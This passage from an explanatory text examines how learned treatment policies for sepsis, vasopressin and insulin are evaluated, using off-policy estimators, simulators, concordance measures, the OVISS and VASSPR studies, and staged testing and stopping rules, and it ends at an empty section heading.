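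Gottesman and colleagues suggest evaluating policies that spread their recommendations over several treatments. The next table shows how much this helps in the example of 5,000 patients and ten steps, assuming clinicians choose each of two treatments half the time.

| How often the policy gives its preferred treatment | Approximate ESS |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5 |
| 90% | 36 |
| 75% | 537 |
| 60% | 3,378 |
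| 50%, the same as clinicians | 5,000 |

A policy that gives its preferred treatment 60 per cent of the time is easy to evaluate precisely, but it changes care so little that any improvement may be too small to matter.

### Predicting outcomes with a model

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) uses every patient, whether or not her treatment matched. For each recorded step, it calculates a target:

r + γ Σ π_e(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′)

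The sum runs over the treatments available in the next state. This rule resembles the one for learning a policy, but it averages the values of the treatments the policy would give instead of taking the maximum. Designers train a model to predict these targets from the state and treatment, recalculate the targets with the new predictions, and repeat until the values settle. The estimate is the average value of the policy's treatments in patients' first states.

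Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent the true values and that the records cover the policy's treatments. Where the records don't cover them, the model extrapolates from other treatments, and its output doesn't mark those predictions as guesses. Its estimates therefore tend to be stable and precise even when they are wrong.

Doubly robust estimation starts from a model's prediction and uses weighted patients to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over all patients of

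R̂(s,π_e) + ρ × (r − R̂(s,a))

where R̂(s,π_e) is the predicted reward under the new policy, R̂(s,a) is the predicted reward for the treatment the patient received, and ρ is the ratio π_e/π_b for that treatment.

Suppose that 20 of 100 similar patients received norepinephrine and 16 of them survived. The policy would give it to everyone, and the model predicts 90 per cent survival. Each of the 20 has a weight of 5. Outcomes exceeded the prediction by 0.1 for each of the 16 survivors and fell short of it by 0.9 for each of the four who died, so the errors sum to −2. Multiplying by 5 and dividing by 100 patients gives a correction of −10 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to the observed 80 per cent. If the model had predicted 80 per cent, the correction would have been zero, even with the wrong weights. The method is called doubly robust because only the model or the weights need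 to be right.

If both are wrong, it offers no such protection. With several steps, the method adds a correction at each step, multiplied by the product of all the ratios so far, so the weights become enormous again.

The choice of method can matter more than the choice of policy. Purwanti and Hasya Puspa Kasih (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, evaluated one policy in three ways:

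| Method | Learned policy | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 9.18 | 8.60 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 18.42 | 17.76 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.80 | 17.50 |

The policy scores 0.3 to 0.7 higher than the clinicians in every row. But the clinicians' score differs by about 9 between the first two rows, even though it can be calculated directly from their patients' recorded outcomes. Unless the methods count rewards differently, at least one has an error many times larger than the policy's advantage. Chun's (2026) thesis on vasopressors also found wide variation and overlapping intervals with weighted importance sampling and FQE. *Position* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on public sepsis data, in which random treatment sometimes beat the learned policies, depending on the evaluation method and the reward.

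### An advantage that rests on two patients

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, used two methods on each policy and published the diagnostics. In their system, a language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes eight treatments, and a second model picks the one with the highest estimated value. They tested it on 500 patients from the Boston database, with +1 for survival and −1 for death:

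| Policy | Doubly robust | FQE | ESS, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, as modelled | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
| Pei and colleagues' policy | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |
| Imitation of clinicians by a small network | −0.481 | 0.583 | 2.5 |
| Policy in the style of the AI Clinician | −0.517 | 0.646 | 1.0 |
| Random treatment | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 |

Pei and colleagues' policy beat the clinicians by 0.214 (95 per cent interval 0.091 to 0.300) under FQE and by 0.118 under the doubly robust method. They consider agreement between the two methods more informative than either result alone, because the methods tend to fail for different reasons. But the doubly robust estimate starts from FQE's predictions, so the two results are not independent.

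The other columns give more reason to doubt the estimates. One patient accounted for two thirds of the new policy's total weight. Random treatment scored −1.498, although the lowest possible score is −1. Even a network trained only to imitate clinicians had an ESS of 2.5, because small differences from the modelled clinicians multiplied over the stay. The clinicians' ESS of 500 doesn't show that the method is reliable, because comparing a policy with itself makes every weight 1.

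The interval around the 0.214 advantage looks narrow for an estimate with an effective sample size of 1.9. Pei and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling the same patients without retraining the models. If the few heavily weighted patients did well, resampling cannot show what the estimate would have been if one of them had died.

Converting the estimated value into a death rate is a quick check that a clinician can follow. In this test set, 15.2 per cent of patients died. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 and stays of the same average length, a value of 0.881 means about 2 per cent would die under the policy. Changing fluid and vasopressor doses is very unlikely to prevent six deaths in seven. Gottesman and colleagues made the same conversion for one of their own model-based estimates and found it implied no deaths and much shorter stays.

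FQE's result is more modest, but it can be checked against the clinicians' real outcomes. These average roughly 0.64 after discounting, while FQE estimated 0.567. That error is more than half of the 0.118 advantage. The error may be the same for both policies and cancel out, but the records can't show whether it is.

At a Beijing hospital, Pei and colleagues controlled the weights more carefully, mixing each policy with the clinicians' usual choices until no single patient dominated the estimate and the ESS passed a preset minimum. The advantage was then 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. This does not refute the Boston result, because mixing shrinks a real advantage as well as a false one and the test covered only vasopressor doses. It does show that the reported advantage was much smaller once the estimate had adequate data behind it.

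### What a "superhuman" result rested on

Some researchers avoid weights by testing the policy on simulated patients. Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022), in *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, sorted one-hour blocks of the Boston records into 600 states and counted how often each treatment led from one state to another. Their simulated patients moved between states at those frequencies. They built one simulator from the 80 per cent of records used for training and another from the remaining 20 per cent, and ran 10,000 patients through them under each policy. The table shows the percentage who recovered:

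| Outcome and simulator | Clinicians | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, training records | 88.47 | 99.80 |
| 90 days, test records | 85.41 | 88.76 |
| 28 days, training records | 89.63 | 99.95 |
| 28 days, test records | 89.57 | 87.08 |

The claim in the title is based on the second row, a gain of 3.4 percentage points. In the fourth row, the policy did 2.5 points worse than the clinicians. The 90-day result also came from a single random division of the records. When Böck and colleagues repeated the process for several numbers of states, using ten divisions for each, recovery on the test records fell to about the clinicians' level.

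The learned policy's recovery rate was higher at 90 days than at 28 days, even though everyone who survives for 90 days has also survived for 28. The two figures may come from separately trained policies or different patients. Otherwise, the simulator is wrong by at least 1.7 points, which is half of the claimed gain. Simulating more patients would not help, because it would only make the estimate more precise for simulated patients.

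The near-perfect results on the training records show that the program exploited chance patterns, as it did with the treatments given to only three patients each. The test simulator removes that advantage but has chance patterns of its own, because it was built from a quarter as many records. It also reproduces any confounding in the records, and its simulated patients could behave in ways no real patient does. Under the treatments the policy ranked best, some cycled through the same states forever without recovering or dying, so Böck and colleagues tested a version that gave the top-ranked treatment half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on.

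Researchers still judge sepsis policies this way. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) ranks its method first by simulated return, using a discount factor of 0.7 to emphasise short-term effects. Patients in its training data had about 17 steps each, so a reward at the last step, discounted to the first step, keeps only 0.3 per cent of its value, and the return hardly measures survival.

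### Asking clinicians about treatments nobody gave

Clinicians can fill some of the gaps in the records by predicting what would have happened under another treatment. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) shows that designers can't simply add these predictions to the data as extra patients. Suppose one patient is mildly ill and would survive any treatment, while another is severely ill and would die under any. Survival is 50 per cent whatever the policy. Both received fluid, and a clinician correctly predicts that the first would also have survived with norepinephrine. Counting this prediction as a third patient raises estimated survival to 67 per cent, because mild illness now looks twice as common as severe illness.

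Tang and Wiens instead keep each patient's total weight at 1 and divide it between her real outcome and the labels. When every alternative has a label and the weights are equal, the estimate at each step becomes:

v = π_e(a) × (r + γv′) + Σ π_e(ã) × g(ã)

Here a is the treatment the patient received, and v′ is the estimate from the next step onwards. The sum is over the treatments ã she did not receive, and g(ã) is the clinician's prediction of total future reward after ã.

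For a policy with one recommendation per state, this method follows the real record for as long as clinicians did what the policy recommends. At the first departure, it replaces the rest of the record with the label, which is a clinician's prediction. In the example with 5,000 patients and ten steps, about five patients would keep their real outcomes, and clinicians would have to make predictions for the other 4,995. At three minutes each, those predictions would take about 250 hours. Labelling all 24 alternatives at every step would take 1.2 million predictions, but designers could reuse them for other policies if the predictions did not depend on which policy was followed afterward.

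Tang and Wiens tested the method on 50 datasets from a sepsis simulator, each with 1,000 patients. The simulated clinicians usually chose the best treatment, so departures from it were rarer than in the example. The last column shows how well each method ranked policies from worst to best, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Method | Typical error | ESS | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.113 | 77 | 0.596 |
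| Labels added as extra patients | 0.128 | 207 | 0.089 |
| Reweighted, ideal labels | 0.013 | 994 | 0.995 |
| Reweighted, biased labels | 0.070 | 994 | 0.961 |
| Reweighted, bias corrected | 0.028 | 994 | 0.979 |

An ideal label estimates what would happen if the new policy also chose all the later treatments. Clinicians can hardly know that, so they instead estimate what would happen if usual care followed, which biases the labels. Tang and Wiens corrected for this bias with a rough model of patients built from the records. Even without the correction, adding the labels gave better estimates than the records alone.

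The effective sample size (ESS) was 994 whether the labels were ideal or biased, because it measures only how evenly the weights are spread. Once the calculation includes labels, a high ESS no longer means that the estimate is based on real patients. Random noise in the labels is less harmful than bias because it makes the estimate more variable but leaves it correct on average. Designers can give noisy labels less weight or use a model to fill in missing ones.

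*CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to doubly robust estimation and compares using the labels in the outcome model, in the correction, or in both. It recommends using them in the outcome model alone. In the norepinephrine example, suppose clinicians' labels are too optimistic and lead the model to predict 90 per cent survival when the true rate is 80 per cent. The outcomes of the 20 patients who received the drug still correct the estimate to 80 per cent. If the designers instead treat the 80 labels as outcomes, the labels outnumber the real patients four to one, and the estimate is 88 per cent.

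Mandyam and colleagues prove that their preferred version is right on average even when the labels are biased. The proof assumes that clinicians gave each treatment the policy might choose at least some of the time, and that designers know how often. If nobody had received norepinephrine, there would be no outcomes to correct the model with, and the estimate would stay at 90. The proof therefore doesn't cover entirely new treatments, where designers most need the labels.

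In a simulator of phone prompts that encourage walking, noise in the labels barely changed the error of any version. Bias in the labels increased the error of the versions that used labels in the correction, but hardly affected the preferred version. Mandyam and colleagues then turned to real records of potassium infusions. They used data from patients without kidney disease to estimate how often the doses that doctors give to kidney patients would bring potassium into the normal range within two hours, which they could check against the kidney patients' own results. With 100 labels, the preferred version had the smallest error of all the methods, and importance sampling with labels had the largest.

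Neither study used labels from clinicians. Tang and Wiens generated theirs from the simulator, and the potassium labels came from o1, an OpenAI language model. Predicting a potassium level two hours ahead is also far easier than predicting survival after days of treatment, and *CANDOR* covers only single decisions. Before relying on clinicians' labels for sepsis, designers could hide the outcomes of treatments that patients did receive and ask clinicians to predict them. If clinicians predict 90 per cent survival but only 80 per cent of the patients survived, their other labels are probably too optimistic as well.

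### Agreement with clinicians as a measure of quality

Concordance, the rate at which a policy agrees with clinicians, is easier to calculate than any of these estimates, and researchers often report it beside them. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports concordance and also measures the probability its policy assigns to each clinician's choice. It interprets a low probability as a sign that the choice was poor by the policy's standards, but the disagreement could equally be evidence against the policy.

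Suppose there are two possible treatments and clinicians choose the better one for 80 of 100 patients. A policy that agrees with them on 80 patients could be right for all 100, if it differs only on their 20 mistakes. It could also be right for only 60, if it repeats their mistakes and differs on 20 of their good decisions. A policy that always agreed with them would be right for 80. Concordance with clinicians therefore can't show which policy is best unless someone finds out who was right when they disagreed.

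A policy can also agree closely with doctors because it copies their withdrawal of vasopressors from dying patients, which Ren and Liao call toxic mimicry. They cite studies in which between 0 and 84 per cent of intensive care deaths followed a withdrawal of life support. A policy that agrees closely with doctors in one unit may therefore have learned that unit's approach to end-of-life care.

The other common use of concordance is to compare patients instead of policies, as the AI Clinician's developers did. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between given and recommended doses for their own learned policy. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, so their policy also appeared to be right. But they found the same U-shaped curve for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anyone, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

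For a policy that never treats, the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given is the dose the patient received. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the gap. The other policies produced nearly the same curve because most of their dose levels were tiny compared with the largest doses clinicians gave. Anyone shown a curve of mortality against this gap can ask for the same plot for a policy that never treats. If the two look alike, the curve is not evidence that the recommended doses are better.

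Concordance is still useful for judging how far to trust an estimate. When a policy usually agrees with clinicians, more patients in the records received the treatment it recommends and the effective sample size (ESS) is larger, so the estimate of its value is more precise. Where it disagrees, a few hundred matching patients may be enough to reject a harmful recommendation, but rarely enough to confirm that a recommendation would save two or three more lives per hundred patients.

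## Testing learned policies on patients: vasopressin and insulin

Records can rarely confirm a modest benefit, so the next step is to treat patients and count the outcomes. Both kinds of evidence can be compared for vasopressin, the usual second vasopressor in septic shock. In March 2025 researchers published a learned rule for when to start the drug, and in 2026 others published a large randomised trial of starting it earlier or later.

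### A learned rule for starting vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a rule called OVISS on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. They tested it on another 628 patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from 227 others across the United States. All the patients were already on norepinephrine. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, OVISS decides whether to start vasopressin or wait. It doesn't choose a dose or decide when to stop.

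The reward combined hospital death with lactate, mean arterial pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and lets clinicians reduce norepinephrine, which can also improve the SOFA score. Three of the reward's five parts can therefore improve because one vasopressor has replaced another, even if the patient is no better off.

This table compares the rule's recommendations with what clinicians did at the 227 outside hospitals. The last four rows give medians at the time vasopressin started.

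| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The biggest difference is in how many patients get the drug. The median start under the rule was only an hour earlier, and in the Boston records an hour later.

The rule also had a higher estimated reward than the clinicians under weighted importance sampling, but the difference was not significant in the 628 California patients. In the outside hospitals, treatment that matched the rule was associated with lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent interval 0.73 to 0.91). At that ratio, if 40 of every 100 patients would otherwise die, about 35 would. The odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney support were less than half as high (0.47), while the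 odds of needing a ventilator were the same.

Kalimouttou and colleagues measured concordance hour by hour, so an hour in which the rule and the clinicians both waited counts as a match. Clinicians gave vasopressin at some point to 2,362 of the patients for whom the rule recommended it, but started it in the recommended hour for only 338 of them (14 per cent). The odds ratio therefore includes few patients who started vasopressin when the rule would have started it.

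### How well the result held up

To check for confounding, the researchers calculated an E-value of 1.46, which means that a fairly weak hidden factor could explain the whole association. The records lacked the source of the infection and when clinicians brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess. Either factor could plausibly be that strong. When the researchers also adjusted the analysis of the Pittsburgh records for hospital and intensive care unit characteristics, the odds ratio was 0.87 and its interval just included 1 (0.75 to 1.01).

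As a negative control, they tested whether concordance predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered time blocks. As expected, it didn't. However, a sicker patient is more likely to die in either kind of block, so this control can detect an error in the analysis but not confounding by severity.

Changes to the design affected the results more. With two-hour steps, or with equal weights on the five parts of the reward, the results were no longer statistically significant. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio for death to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. Some variation is natural, since each change produces a somewhat different rule. But a hospital considering OVISS would need a reason, other than the better result, to believe that hourly steps and the original weights were the right choices.

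Comparing outcomes by concordance can make even a simple threshold appear to save lives. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) covers 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to add vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min, and not before. Hospital mortality was 30.6 per cent among patients whose care followed the protocol and 52.6 per cent among the others.

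However, patients also counted as treated according to the protocol if they never needed that much norepinephrine and never got vasopressin. Going by the published percentages, this was true of 63 of the 98 patients in the first group. In the second group, 38 of 57 had reached the threshold without getting vasopressin, so that group was probably already sicker. After adjustment for recorded severity, departing from the protocol was still associated with higher odds of death (odds ratio 2.27, interval 1.08 to 4.85), but de Nadal warns that confounding by indication could remain.

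Kalimouttou and colleagues concluded that their own rule needs randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside.

### A randomised trial of earlier vasopressin

A trial of when to start vasopressin was already under way in Utah and Idaho. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison of two strategies at 13 hospitals run by the health system Intermountain Health. Nurses started a fixed dose of vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine under one strategy, and 0.4 under the other.

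The investigators randomly assigned each hospital, rather than each patient, to a strategy for its first month, and the hospital then switched every month. Patients stayed with the strategy in use when they first received a vasopressor. This design compares each hospital with itself, so differences between hospitals in staff or patients largely cancel out.

The electronic ordering system offered norepinephrine and vasopressin together, with the month's threshold already filled in, and an alert appeared if a doctor ordered norepinephrine alone. Doctors could still choose another threshold or leave vasopressin out. Any patient who met the trial's entry conditions was eligible. PRECIS-2's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* rates the trial 4 or 5 out of 5 on all nine measures of how closely a trial resembles routine care.

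Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026), reporting from Salt Lake City on a trial published in JAMA, says that starting vasopressin earlier improved neither mortality nor other outcomes. Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) reports that the trial included 3,959 patients in 13 American hospitals. The city, the number of hospitals and the comparison all match VASSPR, but the number of patients is nearly twice the 2,050 in the registration that ClinicalTrialsFind's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* reproduces.

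The extra patients make the result more informative. Peltan and colleagues had calculated that 2,050 patients would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in 28-day mortality from 33.0 to 27.6 per cent. On the same assumptions, 3,959 patients give about the same chance of detecting a fall of 4 percentage points, and the margin of error on the difference should be about 3 points. A trial of this size is therefore good evidence against a large benefit, but it could easily fail to detect a benefit of one more life saved per hundred patients.

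An older trial, VASST, had raised hopes of a large benefit. Its investigators randomised 778 patients with septic shock to norepinephrine with or without vasopressin. Survival was similar overall, but among patients on less than 15 µg/min of norepinephrine (about 0.21 µg/kg/min for a 70 kg patient), 26.5 per cent died within 28 days with vasopressin and 35.7 per cent without it, according to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite this subgroup in support of their rule. Peltan and colleagues expected about 70 per cent of VASSPR's patients to reach the lower threshold. If starting early had reduced mortality in that group by 9 percentage points, overall mortality would have fallen by about 6 points, which VASSPR would very probably have detected.

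Because doctors could depart from the strategy, the trial could have missed a smaller benefit. Suppose early vasopressin prevents five deaths per hundred patients who reach the lower threshold. If 80 per cent of these patients start it at that point in the lower-threshold months, and 20 per cent do so in the other months, the strategies change treatment for only 60 per cent, and the expected difference shrinks from five deaths per hundred to three. Peltan and colleagues planned to track departures by recording how many patients got vasopressin and how high the doses of other vasopressors went before it started.

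### Does the trial count against the learned rule?

Some doctors had already taken OVISS as general advice to start vasopressin earlier. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, the intensive care doctor Natalie Achamallah took OVISS to show that patients do better when vasopressin starts earlier, at much lower norepinephrine doses. She said it didn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. VASSPR tested the advice directly, with treatment strategy set by the calendar rather than by how ill patients looked. Its result counts against starting earlier, and is much stronger evidence than a concordance study provides.

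VASSPR also casts some doubt on the OVISS rule itself. The rule would have given vasopressin to 87 per cent of patients, which is close to treating everyone. It would have started the drug at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min, which lies between VASSPR's two thresholds, while the clinicians' median of 0.37 is close to the higher one. If much of the rule's apparent advantage came from starting sooner on average, some of that advantage should have appeared in the trial.

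If the odds ratio of 0.81 applied to every VASSPR patient who reached the lower threshold, and 40 per cent of these patients would otherwise die, overall mortality would fall by about 3.5 percentage points. A trial of 3,959 patients would have roughly a 70 per cent chance of detecting that fall. Finding no significant benefit is therefore about three times as likely if earlier vasopressin does nothing as if it works this well. Such a result should make doctors somewhat more doubtful of the benefit, but not certain that there is none.

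The kidney results from the records and the trial are harder to reconcile. In the records, patients whose treatment matched OVISS had less than half the odds of needing kidney support. VASSPR's main secondary outcome was the number of days patients were alive and free of such support, and the trial found no improvement in its other outcomes. An effect as large as the one in the records should have been easier to detect than a change in mortality, so confounding is a likely explanation for the difference.

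However, VASSPR compared two fixed thresholds and did not test OVISS. The OVISS rule also uses the SOFA score, lactate and time since shock began. Under this rule, a quarter of vasopressin starts came at norepinephrine doses below 0.08 µg/kg/min and a quarter above 0.45, so many patients would have started earlier than under VASSPR's lower threshold or later than under its higher one.

Two patients may both be on 0.15 µg/kg/min, one with a rising lactate four hours into shock and the other stable for a day. Both would receive vasopressin under VASSPR's lower threshold, and neither would under its higher one. A rule that gave it only to the first patient could beat both strategies, even if those strategies had the same average result.

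Kalimouttou and colleagues' data fit this view. They tested three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate passed 4 mmol/L, and all three were associated with higher odds of death than the clinicians' usual care. As another negative control, they tested starting it in everyone two hours after shock began, and found no link with lower mortality (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). They did not find that starting early helps regardless of the patient's condition. But confounding by severity could distort these comparisons too.

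Patient selection can explain only so much. If only the choice of patients mattered, and the rule correctly chose 87 in every 100 for vasopressin, then treating all 100 would show no average benefit only if the drug harmed each of the other 13 nearly seven times as much as it helped each of the 87. The argument for OVISS therefore depends mostly on timing. It requires that the same patient benefits from vasopressin at one hour but not at another, and that the rule can distinguish between them.

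Researchers could test this with VASSPR's data, without enrolling more patients. Peltan and colleagues plan to share de-identified records after publishing the main results. Researchers could then apply the OVISS rule at the point when each patient reached 0.1 µg/kg/min, which is when the two strategies begin to differ. If the rule can identify who should start, the lower threshold should have helped patients with a "start" result more than those with a "wait" result. Both groups would include patients from each strategy, so this comparison avoids most of the confounding in the original study.

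The test would be imprecise. About 2,800 of the patients should have reached the lower threshold. If the rule divided them evenly, the margin of error on the mortality difference would be about 5 percentage points within each half and 7 for the contrast between the halves. A clear failure would still save the cost of a trial, and a promising result would justify randomising patients to treatment with or without the rule's advice.

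### Insulin and anticoagulants

A sepsis policy is hard to test because death has many causes and the result comes weeks after the decision. An insulin policy is easier to test because a glucose reading a few hours later shows whether the last dose was too large or too small, and clinicians can correct the next one. Trials can also be smaller. Investigators need about 1,250 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 30 to 25 per cent. They need about 140 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 1 mmol/L in average glucose, if patients' averages have a standard deviation of 3 mmol/L.

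*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2023) reports an early test of a learned insulin policy on patients. The policy, part of a system called RL-DITR, learns by trying doses on a model of how a patient's glucose responds to insulin. The researchers tested the system in stages, starting in simulation and moving to hospital patients. Reviewers who didn't know where each treatment plan came from rated the system's plans above those of junior and intermediate-level physicians.

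The researchers tested the insulin policy on 16 patients with type 2 diabetes, with physicians supervising. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, which is a useful drop, but the trial had no comparison group. Glucose often falls in hospital anyway, because patients eat regular meals and staff adjust their insulin every day. Patients who enter a trial when their readings are unusually high also tend to have lower ones later, whatever the treatment. The trial showed that the system could be used on a ward, but not whether physicians alone would have done as well.

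Sixteen patients are also too few to show much about safety. Even if none of them had a dangerous fall in glucose, the true risk could be as high as 17 per cent per patient. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 patients without such an event.

Glucose is still only a proxy for how patients fare. In the 2009 NICE-SUGAR trial, investigators randomised about 6,100 intensive care patients to tight or conventional glucose control. Tight control lowered glucose, but 27.5 per cent of those patients died within 90 days, compared with 24.9 per cent under conventional control. With a reward based on the tight target, a learned policy that kept glucose closer to it would have scored higher and probably killed more patients. In insulin trials, investigators can use glucose to find dosing errors quickly, but they still have to count deaths and episodes of low glucose.

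Anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots, show how much the delay matters. Clinicians usually check the effect of a heparin infusion with a clotting test about six hours after changing the rate. Warfarin takes several days to show its full effect, so a program that adjusts it every day is responding partly to doses from earlier in the week. If the test result is too low and the program raises the dose every day until the result rises, the patient will already have had several excessive doses. To learn to wait, the program needs a state that includes recent doses.

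Researchers have studied learned dosing policies for heparin and warfarin without using them to treat patients. Nemati, Ghassemi and Clifford (2016), in *Optimal medication dosing from suboptimal clinical examples*, learned heparin dosing from intensive care records. Anzabi Zadeh, Street and Thomas, in *Optimizing warfarin dosing using deep reinforcement learning*, used simulated patients. A simulator is more credible for warfarin than for sepsis because pharmacologists have good models of how warfarin affects clotting, but those models predict a test result, not whether a particular patient will bleed. A trial of either policy would have to count bleeding and clots separately, since a policy could reduce one by causing more of the other.

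### From silent running to a randomised trial

A hospital can test a policy in stages, so that few patients are exposed to it while its errors are still unknown. In the first stage, silent running, the policy receives live data, and the hospital stores its recommendations but doesn't show them to anyone treating the patients.

Running a policy silently can reveal faults that tests on stored records miss. For example, a laboratory result may be recorded under the time staff drew the blood, even though clinicians saw it an hour later. In live use, the policy has to wait for the result too. The hospital should therefore compare each live recommendation with the one the policy gives when rerun on the finished record. Frequent differences mean that the earlier evaluation used information that won't be available in practice.

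This stage also shows how much the policy would change care. For every 100 patients like those in the OVISS hospitals, the policy would recommend vasopressin for 87, while clinicians would give it to 31. Following the policy would therefore give vasopressin to at least 56 patients who would not otherwise get it. The drug can cut off blood flow to the fingers or the bowel, so clinicians should check a sample of these cases for patients in whom it would have been dangerous.

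Running the policy silently can't show that it improves survival, because every patient still gets ordinary care. Comparing patients whose treatment matched the policy's recommendations with those whose treatment didn't would reintroduce confounding.

In the second stage, supervised use, clinicians approve each recommendation before the patient receives it. RL-DITR's 16-patient trial is an example. The goal is to find common harms and practical problems in a small number of patients, starting with those for whom an error is easiest to reverse. An insulin policy might begin with patients who are awake, eating and having regular glucose tests. The hospital should record what clinicians planned to do before they saw the advice, so that it can tell whether the policy changed their decisions.

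The third stage is the randomised trial. Its size depends on the benefit that investigators expect. These figures assume equal groups, individual randomisation and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference:

| Mortality without the policy | Mortality with the policy | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | about 2,500 |
| 30% | 27% | about 7,100 |
| 30% | 28% | about 16,100 |

A policy that saves two lives per hundred patients would be well worth using, but confirming that benefit takes four times as many patients as VASSPR enrolled. Alternating strategies within routine care, as VASSPR did, is one of the few affordable ways to study that many.

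Investigators must also decide whether to randomise individual patients or whole hospitals. If the same doctor sees advice for some patients and not for others, she may learn what the policy tends to recommend and apply it to everyone, which makes the groups more alike. Switching a whole hospital from month to month reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because doctors remember last month's advice. Randomising individual patients is more efficient if the treatment groups stay distinct. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a Cleveland Clinic pilot, with 300 planned patients, in which software in the health record assigns each patient to early or standard vasopressin. Its main aim is to show that the groups stay distinct, meaning that they start vasopressin at different norepinephrine doses. The same software could deliver a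 learned policy's advice to one group and withhold it from the other.

The comparison should include a simple alternative as well as usual care. If a learned vasopressin rule beats usual care but does no better than a fixed threshold of 0.2 µg/kg/min, a hospital can use the threshold, which any nurse can check.

Consent may be harder to handle than it was in VASSPR. That trial's ethics board waived individual consent partly because both thresholds were within usual practice and doctors could overrule them. A policy that gives a drug to nearly three times as many patients as clinicians do might fall outside usual practice.

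### When to stop

Investigators should write the stopping rules before the first patient enters, because people who have spent years on a system will find reasons to continue. The rule for stopping early for benefit should be strict, because if investigators test for a difference at the usual 5 per cent level five times as data accumulate, a useless treatment has about a 14 per cent chance of appearing to work at least once. VASSPR used the Haybittle-Peto rule, which usually requires a p-value below 0.001 to stop early and so leaves the final test almost unaffected. Its independent safety board checked formally for benefit once, using data from patients in the first eight months, and recommended that the trial continue. The board also reviewed safety every six months.

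For a program that sets insulin doses, six months is too long to wait, so the rule for harm should operate within days and need less evidence. For example, a hospital might pause supervised use if two of the first 20 patients have a glucose below 3 mmol/L. This rule has a 6 per cent chance of pausing the system unnecessarily if the true risk is 2 per cent per patient, and an 82 per cent chance of catching the problem if the risk is 15 per cent. Clinicians should base the numbers in the rule on how much harm they would accept under ordinary care.

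A rule based on deaths should act more slowly, because many patients with septic shock die whatever the treatment, and a few deaths close together may be due to chance. The safety board can compare mortality between the groups at fixed intervals and act on weaker evidence of harm than of benefit.

Some failures should stop the recommendations without a statistical test. If the blood pressure feed is interrupted or the last lactate measurement is twelve hours old, the system should withhold its advice and tell staff why. The same applies when a hospital changes its infusion pumps or its units of measurement. If a norepinephrine dose were recorded in µg/min instead of µg/kg/min, the recorded value would be 70 times too high for a 70 kg patient, and every recommendation based on it would be wrong.

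Finally, designers shouldn't change the policy during a trial unless the protocol specifies in advance how. If they retrain it after the first 500 patients, the results combine outcomes from two policies, and the second may have errors that the first did not. A retrained policy should go back to silent running. This period can be short if the new policy's recommendations rarely differ from the old policy's, and clinicians can review each case where they do.

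## What clinicians catch and miss when they review recommendations

Designers often rely on the clinician who approves each recommendation to catch errors that earlier tests missed. This works only if the clinician can tell a harmful recommendation from a sound one, often within a minute or two.

She can accept harmful advice or reject sound advice. Suppose that 5 per cent of 1,000 recommendations are harmful, and that reviewers reject 70 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the sound ones:

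| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 15 | 35 |
| Sound | 760 | 190 |

Review blocks 35 harmful recommendations but also 190 sound ones. Suppose that, compared with the clinician's own plan, sound recommendations prevent one death per 100 patients and harmful ones cause ten. Following every recommendation would save a net 4.5 lives, and review raises this to 6.1. If harmful recommendations cause only three deaths per 100, review lowers the net saving from 8.0 lives to about 7.2. Review is worthwhile here only if a harmful recommendation causes more than about 5.4 times as many deaths as a sound one prevents.

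### Recognising a dangerous dose

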